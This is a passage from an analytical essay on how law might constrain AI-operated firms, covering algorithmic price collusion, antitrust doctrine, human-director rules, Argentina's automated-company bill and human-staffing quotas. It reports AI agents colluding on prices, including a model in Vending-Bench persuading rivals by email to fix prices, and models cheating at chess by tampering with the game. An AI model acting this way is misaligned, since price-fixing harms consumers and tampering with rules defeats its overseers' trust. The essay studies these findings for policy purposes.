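Experiments can partly answer whether two successor firms with the same AI would compete. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, recorded how profitable they were given what both sellers had charged in the previous round, and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

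With two sellers, a product that cost 1 to make would have sold for about 1.47 under ordinary competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. The programs set prices between these two levels and earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices returned to their old level over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels keep their members from undercutting each other.

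Adding sellers reduced the gain but did not eliminate it; it was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs also learned very slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year. Critics such as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), doubt that programs of this kind could collude in a real market, where conditions change long before the programs finish learning.

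Language models learn much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and sales, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price. With an added reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The agents that charged the most wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war, which may explain the high prices.

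The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the software having to learn that price cuts were unprofitable.

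The researchers could not see how the software worked, and they may have misclassified some stations because they inferred which ones had it. But if the software had only helped stations set better prices, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. They did not, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

Newer experiments suggest that collusion depends heavily on how similar the sellers are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that matched language-model agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent cared less about future profits than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Adding more sellers also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not.

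Successors with the same model, instructions and data would therefore be close to the worst case for collusion. A court could make collusion less likely by creating more than two successors, dividing the data between them and giving them different goals, but each of these measures would make the break-up more expensive. Using models from different developers might also help, though the result for larger and smaller models suggests that different models can still behave too similarly.

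AI agents can also collude openly. In a version of Vending-Bench that Andon Labs reported on in February 2026, several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items.

### When high prices are legal

The emails would help a prosecutor because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so the government has to prove an agreement. Companies have not made an agreement if they keep prices high because each has independently noticed that price cuts start price wars. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour is not illegal in itself. Calvano's programs exchanged no messages and made no promises, so their owners would probably not have broken the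 law.

Crane describes four cases, taken from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, in which it becomes steadily harder to prove an agreement:

- Competitors agree on a price and use an algorithm to carry it out. This is an ordinary cartel.
- Competitors separately hand their pricing to the same outside algorithm. Courts would probably find an agreement here as well.
- Each company writes its own algorithm, knowing that it will probably lead to high prices if the others do the same. Courts would have to stretch the law to cover this.
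- Each company tells an AI to maximise profit, and the AIs discover high prices by themselves. Enforcers may have no way to act.

The second case resembles the Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and that its recommendations helped them avoid undercutting each other. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement without admitting wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least a year old.

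New state laws go further. A New York law in force since December 2025 treats it as an illegal agreement when landlords knowingly or recklessly follow rent recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case to trial.

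These changes would matter if two AI-operated firms rented the same pricing agent from one developer, especially if the developer pooled their data. A court would create much the same arrangement if it gave both successors of a broken-up firm access to one jointly run pricing system. But the settlement does not affect firms whose agents each learn independently from public prices, and California still requires proof of a conspiracy or coercion, so the fourth case remains largely legal.

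Merger control is better suited to this problem because it doesn't depend on proving an agreement. The European Commission draft requires the Commission to show only that a merger would make coordination more likely, easier or more stable. The draft notes that AI can help firms monitor each other's prices, and that a shared provider of automated pricing may make coordination easier. The Commission could therefore block a merger that would leave three AI-operated bookkeeping firms in a market, on the grounds that their agents would probably learn not to compete. It could not use this power if the market had shrunk to three firms because the others failed.

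### Rivals inside one company

Crane asks whether the law could create competition within a firm if competition between firms disappears. A regulator would divide a giant company into units that share its technology but make their own commercial decisions. It could order the AI in charge of each product to act as if that product were the firm's only business. It could also create several units for the same product and tell each AI to treat the others as competitors. For example, the bookkeeper might have to run five units on one $10 million system, which would preserve its economies of scale and give clients five prices to choose from.

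American law treats the units of a company as one actor. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. If the five bookkeeping units agreed to charge $1,000, they would be setting one company's price, which is lawful. A legislature would have to change this rule and define which units must act independently.

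Crane also expects the policy to backfire when the units are successive stages of production. In the earlier example of the motor and the pump, a second monopoly markup raised the price of a pump from $60 to $80 and halved sales to 20. Suppose the regulator also separates the shop that sells the pumps, at no extra cost. With three markups, the price would be $90 and only 10 pumps would be sold. Total profit would be $700, compared with $1,600 under a single markup, so both customers and shareholders would be worse off.

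This argument against separating successive stages doesn't apply to several units that make the same motor. Crane's objection to those units is that their AIs might learn to collude, just as separate firms' AIs might. Unlike separate firms, the units would also share a parent company that keeps all the profits and writes their agents' instructions. The parent would lose money if the units competed as ordered, so a regulator would have to watch for small changes to the agents' instructions or training that made the units compete less.

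A regulator could at least test for this, for instance by cutting one unit's price in a simulation and seeing whether the others punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did. But Crane points out that even if the units competed fiercely, economic power would stay within the same company. Clients might get bookkeeping for little more than $200, while the owners of a conglomerate with a tenth of every market would still control a tenth of the economy.

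## Does company law already require people in a company?

In the United States, Britain and Germany, an ordinary company needs at least one human director or manager, but no human employees. These rules give courts someone to hold responsible, but they don't limit what the company does or how large it grows. An AI-operated firm with a tenth of every market could comply as easily as a small shop. American law may contain a loophole that would let software control a company with no people in it. Argentina's government wants to create a legal category for companies that operate without staff.

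### One human director

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. Other states have similar rules. A Delaware corporation needs only one director, who may also own all the shares and hold every office. The state doesn't require the director to live in the United States, work set hours or hire anyone.

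The director must still pay some attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of an ice-cream maker to proceed after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The director of an AI-operated firm would therefore need some way to learn of serious problems, but could leave the decisions to the agents. If the bookkeeping firm's agents made one decision a day for each of 100,000 clients, a director who checked one a minute for eight hours a day would see 480, less than 0.5%. Shareholders bring such lawsuits on the company's behalf, so a director who owns all the shares faces little risk of one unless the company goes bankrupt.

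The requirement may even favour large firms slightly. A director paid $500,000 a year costs a bookkeeping firm with 100,000 clients $5 per client, but costs a rival with 10,000 clients $50 per client.

*Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025), a note in the UC Law Journal, argues that corporations should be free to appoint AI directors alongside humans and organisations. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can benefit a company in ways that humans cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that the change would fit the American preference for freedom of contract and be simple to put into law.

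Allowing AI directors would make liability difficult to enforce. A human director can lose their savings or go to prison, and a court can bar them from running other companies. Because an AI has no savings or liberty to lose, the law would have to make its owner, developer or insurer pay for its mistakes. A board that kept one human member would partly avoid this problem, though that person might take the blame for decisions they had little chance of understanding.

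British and German law set similar minimums, except for German stock corporations:

| Type of company | Who must be human | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every director | 1 |
| British company, private or public | At least one director | 1 |
| German private company (GmbH) | Every managing director | 1 |
| German stock corporation (AG) | Everyone on the management and supervisory boards | 4 |

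A British company may have other companies as additional directors. Parliament passed a general ban on this in 2015, but ten years later the government had still not brought it into force. Since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity, which makes it harder to register a fictitious person as a director.

A German stock corporation needs at least three people on its supervisory board, and none of them may also sit on the management board. German employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. An AI-operated firm could grow very large without having more than 500 employees, in which case its workers would not get those seats.

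### A company with no members

The American rule that directors must be human applies to corporations, but many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC can have another company as its manager. Its operating agreement, the contract that sets out how it works, can also replace many of the standard rules.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility would allow an AI to control an LLC without any human involvement. The method has four steps:

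1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The person transfers the AI system and some money to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, leaving an LLC with no members that still has to follow the AI's decisions.

The LLC is already a legal person, and it could own property, sign contracts and sue on the AI's instructions without the AI becoming one.

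The most obvious objection is that LLC statutes already address the fourth step. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't among the rules that the act says an agreement cannot change. However, the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court could decide that it lapses when the last member leaves. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that Bayern's reading conflicts with the wording and purpose of these laws. Delaware's statute normally gives an LLC 90 days to find a successor after it loses its last member.

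Bayern also proposed a version that avoids the 90-day rule. A person sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and resigns from both. Each LLC still has a member, although neither has a human owner. A court might refuse to recognise the arrangement, and a legislature could easily ban it by requiring every chain of ownership to end with a human. No court appears to have ruled on either version.

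Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, worries more about competition between states than about the details of one statute. States earn fees from the companies they register, and a company can move its registration if a state's rules become inconvenient. In a passage that Davis quotes, LoPucki concludes that this makes it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities". LoPucki's main concern is crime by software that hides behind anonymous companies. But a firm that wanted to dominate bookkeeping would have little reason to take the legal risk of operating without people, since it could pay a human director.

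### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. All three laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, partly in response to campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and forests.

None of these laws stops AI from managing a company. A corporation owned by people remains a legal person even if AI agents do all its work, and the agents need no rights of their own. The laws might help a court to reject Bayern's LLC, because recognising a company that exists only to carry out an AI's decisions comes close to recognising the AI. But the LLC would hold the rights, not the AI, so the wording of the laws doesn't settle whether they rule it out.

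House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, proposed to bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. Even under that rule, a company could put one person in each required post and let AI agents do the rest of the work.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentine law does not currently allow for a company without people, or without legal persons that people represent, according to El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. Milei has promoted the bill as creating a "non-human corporation".

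Under the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), almost any company could qualify as an "automated company" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operations. The company would have to declare this in its articles and add the word "Automatizada" to its name. If its agents caused damage, it would pay compensation from its own assets.

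The ordinary rules on management would still apply. Every company would need an administrator, either a human or another company that appoints one human to do the job. Administrators would have to act loyally and diligently and could not delegate the office, so a court would have to decide how closely a person must supervise a company that supposedly runs without people. The founders of a simplified type of company could reduce some of the duties its administrators owe to it. According to Diario Judicial (2026), the most delicate legal problem is how to establish intention, liability and proof when a business has no human operators.

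The bill would also create the decentralised autonomous operating company, or DAO, which would follow governance rules built partly or wholly into software. A DAO would need at least one human legal representative for any act that requires human involvement. If anti-money-laundering rules required it to register with the financial authorities, one of its representatives would have to serve as compliance officer.

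Each DAO would also have a promoter, who signs the founding documents. The promoter would have unlimited liability only for the debts of setting up the DAO, and would be free of them once it registers. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) therefore overstates the promoter's role when it describes the bill as keeping a human "on the hook" for the company's debts. The draft also requires only that the promoter be a "person", so another company could apparently do the job. The human representative would be liable only for intentional harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the company's rules or its instructions.

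Suppose a DAO with $10,000 in assets causes $5 million of damage through an honest mistake by its agents. Its victims could recover $10,000. To get more, they would have to show that the representative had broken one of those rules, or persuade a court to make the owners pay. The bill would allow courts to do this only in exceptional cases, when someone uses a company to break the law or defeat other people's rights.

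The bill would also make it easier for a company to enter many industries. A company's stated purposes could be unrelated, and a company that stated none could carry on any lawful business. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, notes that public registries could not add restrictions. An automated bookkeeping firm could therefore move into insurance, housebuilding and shoes without changing its articles.

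Congress has made slow progress with the bill. At a Senate committee hearing in June, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, argued that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee took up the bill again in August, with specialists still divided (La Prensa 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). The bill had not become law by 27 September, when ABC Color quoted experts who called it a leap into the void (ABC Color 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*). A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies, whose title includes "human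 responsibility", also covers automated companies and DAOs (Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*).

### Milei and Harari

Milei argued for the plan in the Financial Times on 7 June. He compared it to the invention of limited liability, which allowed the Dutch East India Company to raise money for long trading voyages and helped make Amsterdam a centre of world finance. He hopes Buenos Aires can benefit in the same way. According to The Next Web, he later added that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate because regulators would have a named company to deal with.

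The second argument has some merit, because a public list of automated companies would help any government that wanted to tax them, inspect them or limit their size. But a firm could probably stay off the list by giving one employee a necessary job, since the definition covers only companies that need no people for ordinary operations.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. In his reply, translated into Italian as *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) argues that human executives obey the law partly because they fear prison, which means nothing to an AI, and that an AI facing bankruptcy might do anything to avoid it. He cites experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing at chess often cheated by tampering with the game. He also notes that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and built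 Batavia there as the capital of a private empire. Harari fears that a country that recognises non-human companies could end up under their rule, because they could own property, hire people and donate to political campaigns.

Harari describes companies that act without human involvement, but companies under the bill would keep a human administrator or legal representative. His point about prison still matters if that person knows little about what the agents are doing, because a court could rarely prove that the person had committed a crime.

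Fines could replace prison to some extent, since an AI that maximises profit would treat them as a cost. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in five. The fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the offence unprofitable. A conglomerate could pay that, but a company with $10,000 in assets could not. Harari's objection is therefore stronger for small shell companies than for large firms, unless a large firm uses shell companies for its riskiest work.

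### The tools governments already have

Davis argues that governments can restrain companies without employees because they set the rules for the labour, products and legal structures that every business depends on. Labour law could treat anyone who meets basic conditions as an employee, and antitrust and consumer law could limit price discrimination. Company law could require owners and directors to identify themselves, which would prevent non-human entities from owning a business.

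The labour rule would matter most to platforms that rely on contractors, such as DoorDash. Davis also describes American apps on which nurses compete for hospital shifts by offering to work for less. As employees, the nurses would be entitled to a minimum wage. The rule would not affect a bookkeeping firm whose workers are all AI agents, and it might give platforms another reason to replace people with machines. Limits on price discrimination would stop an AI from charging each client the most that client would pay, but the firm could still serve every client at a single price.

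Federal labour and antitrust laws apply wherever in the United States a company is registered, so it could not avoid them by re-registering in another state. Ownership rules are more exposed to the competition between states that worries LoPucki, unless Congress sets them nationally. A literal ban on non-human owners would also outlaw ordinary subsidiaries, so a workable version would have to require human owners at the end of each ownership chain. That would block Bayern's pair of LLCs, but not a giant AI-operated firm with human shareholders.

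The United States moved away from this kind of transparency in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their human owners to the federal government.

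## Would a minimum number of humans keep a firm small?

Requiring an AI-operated firm to employ a fixed number of people would barely limit its growth, and would hurt its smaller rivals more. Requiring people to make up a fixed share of its workforce could limit its size if agents coordinate better than humans do, but a share low enough to be affordable would do little to restrain a giant firm. A few people in the right jobs could still be valuable because they can refuse to take part in wrongdoing or report it.

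### Four designs and three aims

A legislature could write a human-staffing requirement in four ways:

- Headcount: the company must employ a set number of people, such as ten.
- Share: people must make up a set share of the company's workers, such as 20%, and each AI agent counts as a worker.
- Ratio: the company must employ one person for every $1 million of revenue, or for every so many units of computing.
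- Decision roles: people must hold certain posts or make certain decisions, such as approving large payments.

Supporters of a staffing minimum might want it to slow a firm's growth, to keep people inside the firm who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing, or to preserve jobs. These aims call for different designs. If a firm met the minimum by paying a thousand people to do nothing, those people would keep their incomes, but they would not slow the firm down or notice fraud.

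| Design | Slower growth | People who can refuse or report | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Almost none | Some, if they see important work | Very few |
| Share | Some, if people and agents work together | Some, if they see important work | Many, if regulators can count agents |
| Ratio | Only if the ratio rises with size | Little by itself | Many |
| Decision roles | Only if each decision takes a person's time | Most | Few |

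The few published proposals are about jobs and oversight, not the size of firms. McNamara and Marpu (2025), in *Exponential Shift*, recommend 30% human staff in automated sectors. They credit the idea to labour economists, but the source they cite is a news story about Iceland's shorter working week, and they don't explain why they chose 30%. Gartner has forecast "certified human quotas" by 2032. Its Ania Krasniewska expects companies to need clear processes for redeploying employees and a way to prove that they are doing it, according to Briefly's *In the AI age, there's a new frontier in workplace diversity*. By contrast, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines British AI policy, argues that regulation to halt automation is unlikely to be the best option and favours helping workers adapt, for instance by teaching them to use AI.

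Hale (2026) reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that California no longer lets employers use AI alone to fire or discipline a worker. If an employer relies mainly on AI for such a decision, a human reviewer must back it up with other information, such as personnel files or peer reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). But a firm with no employees has nobody to fire, so this law would not make it hire a reviewer.

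### What a required share would do

The best-size formula from Imas and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a required share could achieve. They do not apply it to staffing rules, so the numbers below are an illustration and not a result from their paper. Suppose AI agents have a coordination of 1.05, which is high enough for a firm made up only of agents to gain from growing without limit. People have 0.75, like the coders and writers in the model, and everyone is equally skilled at the tasks themselves. If h is the share of people in the firm, its average coordination is:

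c = 1.05 × (1 − h) + 0.75 × h = 1.05 − 0.30h

A finite best size exists only if c is below 1, so h must be more than one sixth, or about 17%. The best size is then:

m* = 1.75/(0.30h − 0.05) − 1

| Human share | Best size, in workers | Output per worker at that size | Loss per worker if the firm grows to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth or less | no finite best size | keeps rising | none |
| 20% | 174 | 5.4 | 3% |
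| 25% | 69 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 30% | about 43 | 4.8 | 16% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 3.9 | 41% |

The last column matters more than the best size. Under a 20% rule, a firm that grew to 10,000 workers anyway would lose only 3% of its output per worker, and almost any ordinary economy of scale would make up for that. The bookkeeping firm, for example, cuts its cost per client by a third when it grows from 50,000 clients to 100,000. A 50% rule would be a real deterrent to growth.

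The share of humans needed also depends on how well agents and people coordinate. If a is the agents' coordination score and b is the people's, the human share h must be more than (a − 1)/(a − b). If the agents' score rose from 1.05 to 1.20, the minimum would rise from 17% to 44%, so the legislature would have to keep raising the quota as agents improved. A firm could also weaken the quota by hiring people who coordinate unusually well. An example in Imas and colleagues includes human coordinators who score 0.97. They are weak at coding and writing but make everyone around them more productive. If a firm filled its quota with such people, they would have to make up more than 62.5% of its workers before the firm had a best size.

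With today's agents, requiring a minimum number of humans would favor larger firms instead of keeping them small. In Ord's experiments, agents' coordination was below 0.75, so adding people would raise the firm's average coordination. If agents are at 0.60, a firm of only agents works best with about three workers, and a half-human firm works best with about four.

All these figures assume that the people take part in the work, because the formula averages coordination over everyone who has to work together. If the firm paid the human fifth of its staff to stay at home, its agents would still coordinate at 1.05 among themselves, and the firm could keep growing. The quota would add a quarter of a salary to the cost of each agent, whatever the firm's size. Putting the people in a separate department whose work the agents never needed would have much the same effect.

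### Ten people in a growing firm

If the required number of people is fixed, they become a smaller share of the firm as it grows. In a firm that employs ten people and adds only agents, the human share is 10/m and average coordination is 1.05 − 3/m, where m is the total number of people and agents. That average reaches 1 at 60 workers. Output per worker rises even before then, because each added agent reduces the people's effect on the average.

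| Workers in total | Output per worker with ten people | Output per worker with agents only | Loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 37% |
| 60 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 19% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0.3% |

The rule would cut a small newcomer's output per worker by more than a third but barely reduce a large competitor's. The ten salaries are also a fixed cost, which the large company can spread over far more customers. Exempting small companies would spare the newcomer but would not restrict the large company's growth.

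Legal costs could have a similar effect. Spencer Hamer, an employment lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that litigation over an earlier version of California's law would be especially hard on small businesses, because large ones at least have the resources to try to comply.

Tying the minimum to revenue avoids this problem because the required number of people grows with the firm. But a constant ratio doesn't limit size either. If a firm must employ one person per $1 million of revenue and pays each $100,000, the required salaries come to 10% of revenue whether it sells $10 million or $10 billion a year. To discourage growth, the ratio would have to rise with revenue. For example, a firm might have to employ one person per $1 million up to $1 billion of revenue and three per $1 million above that, so that required salaries came to 30% of each extra dollar of revenue.

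### People who can refuse or report

Companies run by people need their employees' cooperation, and employees can strike, resign or talk to journalists. A comment on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI would have "no disgruntled employees" for competitors to poach or bribe into becoming informants. Bostrom counted this as an advantage for the AI, but it also means the public loses a safeguard.

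The chance that someone reports wrongdoing depends on how many people know about it, not on their share of the workforce. Suppose each employee who sees evidence of a serious crime has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If ten employees see it, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If fifty see it, the chance is 92%. A fixed headcount could therefore make reporting more likely, even though it does little to slow growth. But ten people can't see much of what 10,000 agents do, and a chief executive who wanted to prevent reports would hire loyal friends. A useful rule would give the human staff access to the agents' instructions and records, an outside regulator to report to, and protection from dismissal.

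Employees would find it harder to stop a firm's decision by refusing to take part than to report it. A strike stops a factory because the machines need workers, but a firm whose AI agents can do everything could carry on without its employees. People can block a decision only if it cannot go ahead without them, for instance if the firm's bank will not release more than $10 million without two employees' approval. The firm might still replace employees until it found two who would sign. A law could make this harder by requiring the bank to tell the regulator about every refusal.

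Human reviewers may also stop paying attention. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon, which found that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable. If the agents are right 999 times out of 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything will look almost perfect.

The law could require a minimum review time for each decision instead of just a signature. If a person had to spend a minute on each of the bookkeeping firm's 100,000 daily decisions, the firm would need 209 reviewers working eight hours a day. At $100,000 a year each, they would roughly double the cost per client, from $200 to $409. A newcomer would pay about the same per client, so the rule would not favour the large firm. However, the reviewers might not catch many mistakes. It would be much cheaper to reserve human review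 for the decisions that could do the most damage, such as very large payments and changes to the agents' own instructions.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposed giving the job to AI staff that follow the law and the company's rules, instead of just obeying the chief executive, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such agents could read every message in the company, which no human staff could do. But someone would have to check that the company had not retrained them, and copies of one model may share the same weaknesses, as the two lenient agents in Anthropic's *Project Vend* did. An employer cannot, by contrast, change its human employees' values overnight. Using both AIs and humans would probably be best, with AI agents searching for problems and a few protected employees receiving their reports.

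### The case for preserving jobs

A rule that preserved jobs might benefit companies as well as workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry whose workers are also its customers. When one of ten equal firms automates a job, it keeps all the savings in wages but bears only a tenth of the fall in spending, while the other nine firms bear the rest.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. With the proportions in one of the paper's examples, automating the task saves $70 and reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into a task rises by $1 with each further 1% of tasks automated. Each of the ten firms counts only its own $3.50 share of the lost spending, so it keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $66.50, which happens at 66.5% of its tasks. If the firms counted the full $35, they would stop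 at 35%, and all ten would earn more.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation and do not test a quota. In their basic model, however, requiring people to do at least 65% of the tasks in every firm would give the same result as the tax, because each firm would automate up to the limit. The model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) similarly implies that a firm will employ no more people than the minimum if AI does a task more cheaply after allowing for risk.

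This argument does not apply to a monopolist, which bears the whole fall in spending on its industry's products and so has no reason to automate too much. It therefore supports quotas in competitive industries, where limiting the size of firms is least necessary.

A quota is also easier to administer than help reserved for people who lost their jobs to automation. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, raises the problem of proving that automation caused a particular person's job loss. With a quota, a regulator would only have to count the people still employed.

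But governments can support workers without telling companies whom to employ. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed paying unemployment benefits for a full year, twice as long as now, whenever unemployment rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A Minnesota bill described in FOX 9's *AI replacement soft landing* would make companies that replace ten or more employees with AI give 90 days' notice and pay for retraining. It would not affect a start-up with no employees to replace. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) discusses job guarantees, under which the state provides the work. These could preserve some of the benefits of work beyond pay without making companies invent tasks for people they do not need.

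### Ways around the rule

A share requirement depends on counting agents, but it is unclear what counts as one agent. A firm with ten people and forty agents has a human share of 20%. If it replaces the forty agents with ten that each work four times as fast, the share rises to 50%, although the people do no more of the work than before.

Computing is harder to disguise. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. A staffing rule could use the same unit, but a better model might do the same job with a tenth of the tokens, and nobody knows how many tokens equal one worker. McNamara and Marpu estimate that customer service representatives handle 1,200 tokens an hour and software developers 3,000, but also that people can process between 5,000 and 20,000. Revenue is a better basis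 for a quota because tax authorities already check it.

The rule also needs a test for which companies it covers, and the number of employees is a bad one. A New York bill would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring and business practices, but only from businesses with more than 50 employees (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). An AI-operated firm with five employees and $1 billion in revenue would not have to report. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot measure aimed at AI developers, uses a better test. A developer counts as large if it meets any two of six conditions, which include a value above $10 billion, AI revenue above $500 million a year and more than 500 staff working on AI.

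Contractors could distort the count in either direction. DoorDash could meet almost any quota if each of its eight million drivers counted as a worker, however rarely they drove. If contractors never counted, DoorDash would seem to depend on far fewer people than it does. Counting paid hours would solve most of this distortion, since a driver who works four hours a week would count as a tenth of a full-time worker.

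A company could also buy AI work from a supplier instead of running its own agents. The best answer is to base the quota on value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and spends $80 million of it on AI work from a supplier that buys nothing from anyone else. At one person per $1 million of value added, the company must employ 20 people and the supplier 80. The total is still 100 people, as it would be without outsourcing, as long as the same law covers both companies. Value added is also fairer than revenue to wholesalers and traders, who spend most of their revenue on the goods they resell.

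An owner might split one business into a hundred companies, each just below the threshold. The law could treat companies under common control as one, which would require tracing the chains of ownership that Carvalho describes. But a conglomerate could then buy a restaurant chain, count the waiters towards its quota and run its bookkeeping business without any people. This hardly matters if the aim is to preserve jobs, but if the aim is to slow growth or to have witnesses inside the firm, each business has to meet the quota separately.

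Token jobs are the hardest to prevent. Inspectors could study the agents' records to see how much of the work people do, or send the human staff home for a day and see what stops. The firm could respond by inventing steps that need a person, such as a click before each invoice goes out. Inspectors might need their own AI agents to read the records. Carl Shulman, in a paper quoted in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, similarly suggested that limits on firms staffed by software copies of human minds might be hard to enforce without police officers who are also software copies.

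### The cost in lost output

In the illustration, a firm of 10,000 agents without people produces 9.1 per worker. Even in a firm of the best size, a 20% human share would reduce this by about 40%, and a 50% share by 57%. The firm would also spend more on labour. McNamara and Marpu put human labour at $14 to $55 an hour and AI at $0.10 to $0.50 for basic text processing. At the lowest human wage and the highest AI cost, a workforce that is 30% human costs an average of $4.55 an hour per worker, about nine times as much as agents alone.

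Not all of that is a loss to the country, because the wages are the employees' income. Society loses little if the employees would otherwise be out of work, but if they would otherwise be nurses or builders, it loses the care or houses they would have provided.

A 20% human share is a poor way to keep firms small because it sacrifices a great deal of output to make a giant firm 3% less productive than one of the best size. A cap on market share would limit size directly. Human oversight costs much less than a 20% share, since fifty well-paid employees with protected jobs and full access to the agents' records might cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales.

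## What have staffing mandates done in other industries?

Many laws already require staff for work that machines or smaller crews could do. The rules for petrol stations, shops, hospitals and railways have generally kept people at work, sometimes at a small cost to customers. Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect safety or jobs, so they offer almost no evidence on whether staffing rules limit concentration. French laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees are more informative. They may have made large firms slightly smaller, but they also gave firms a reason to misreport their number of employees.

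### Attendants at petrol stations

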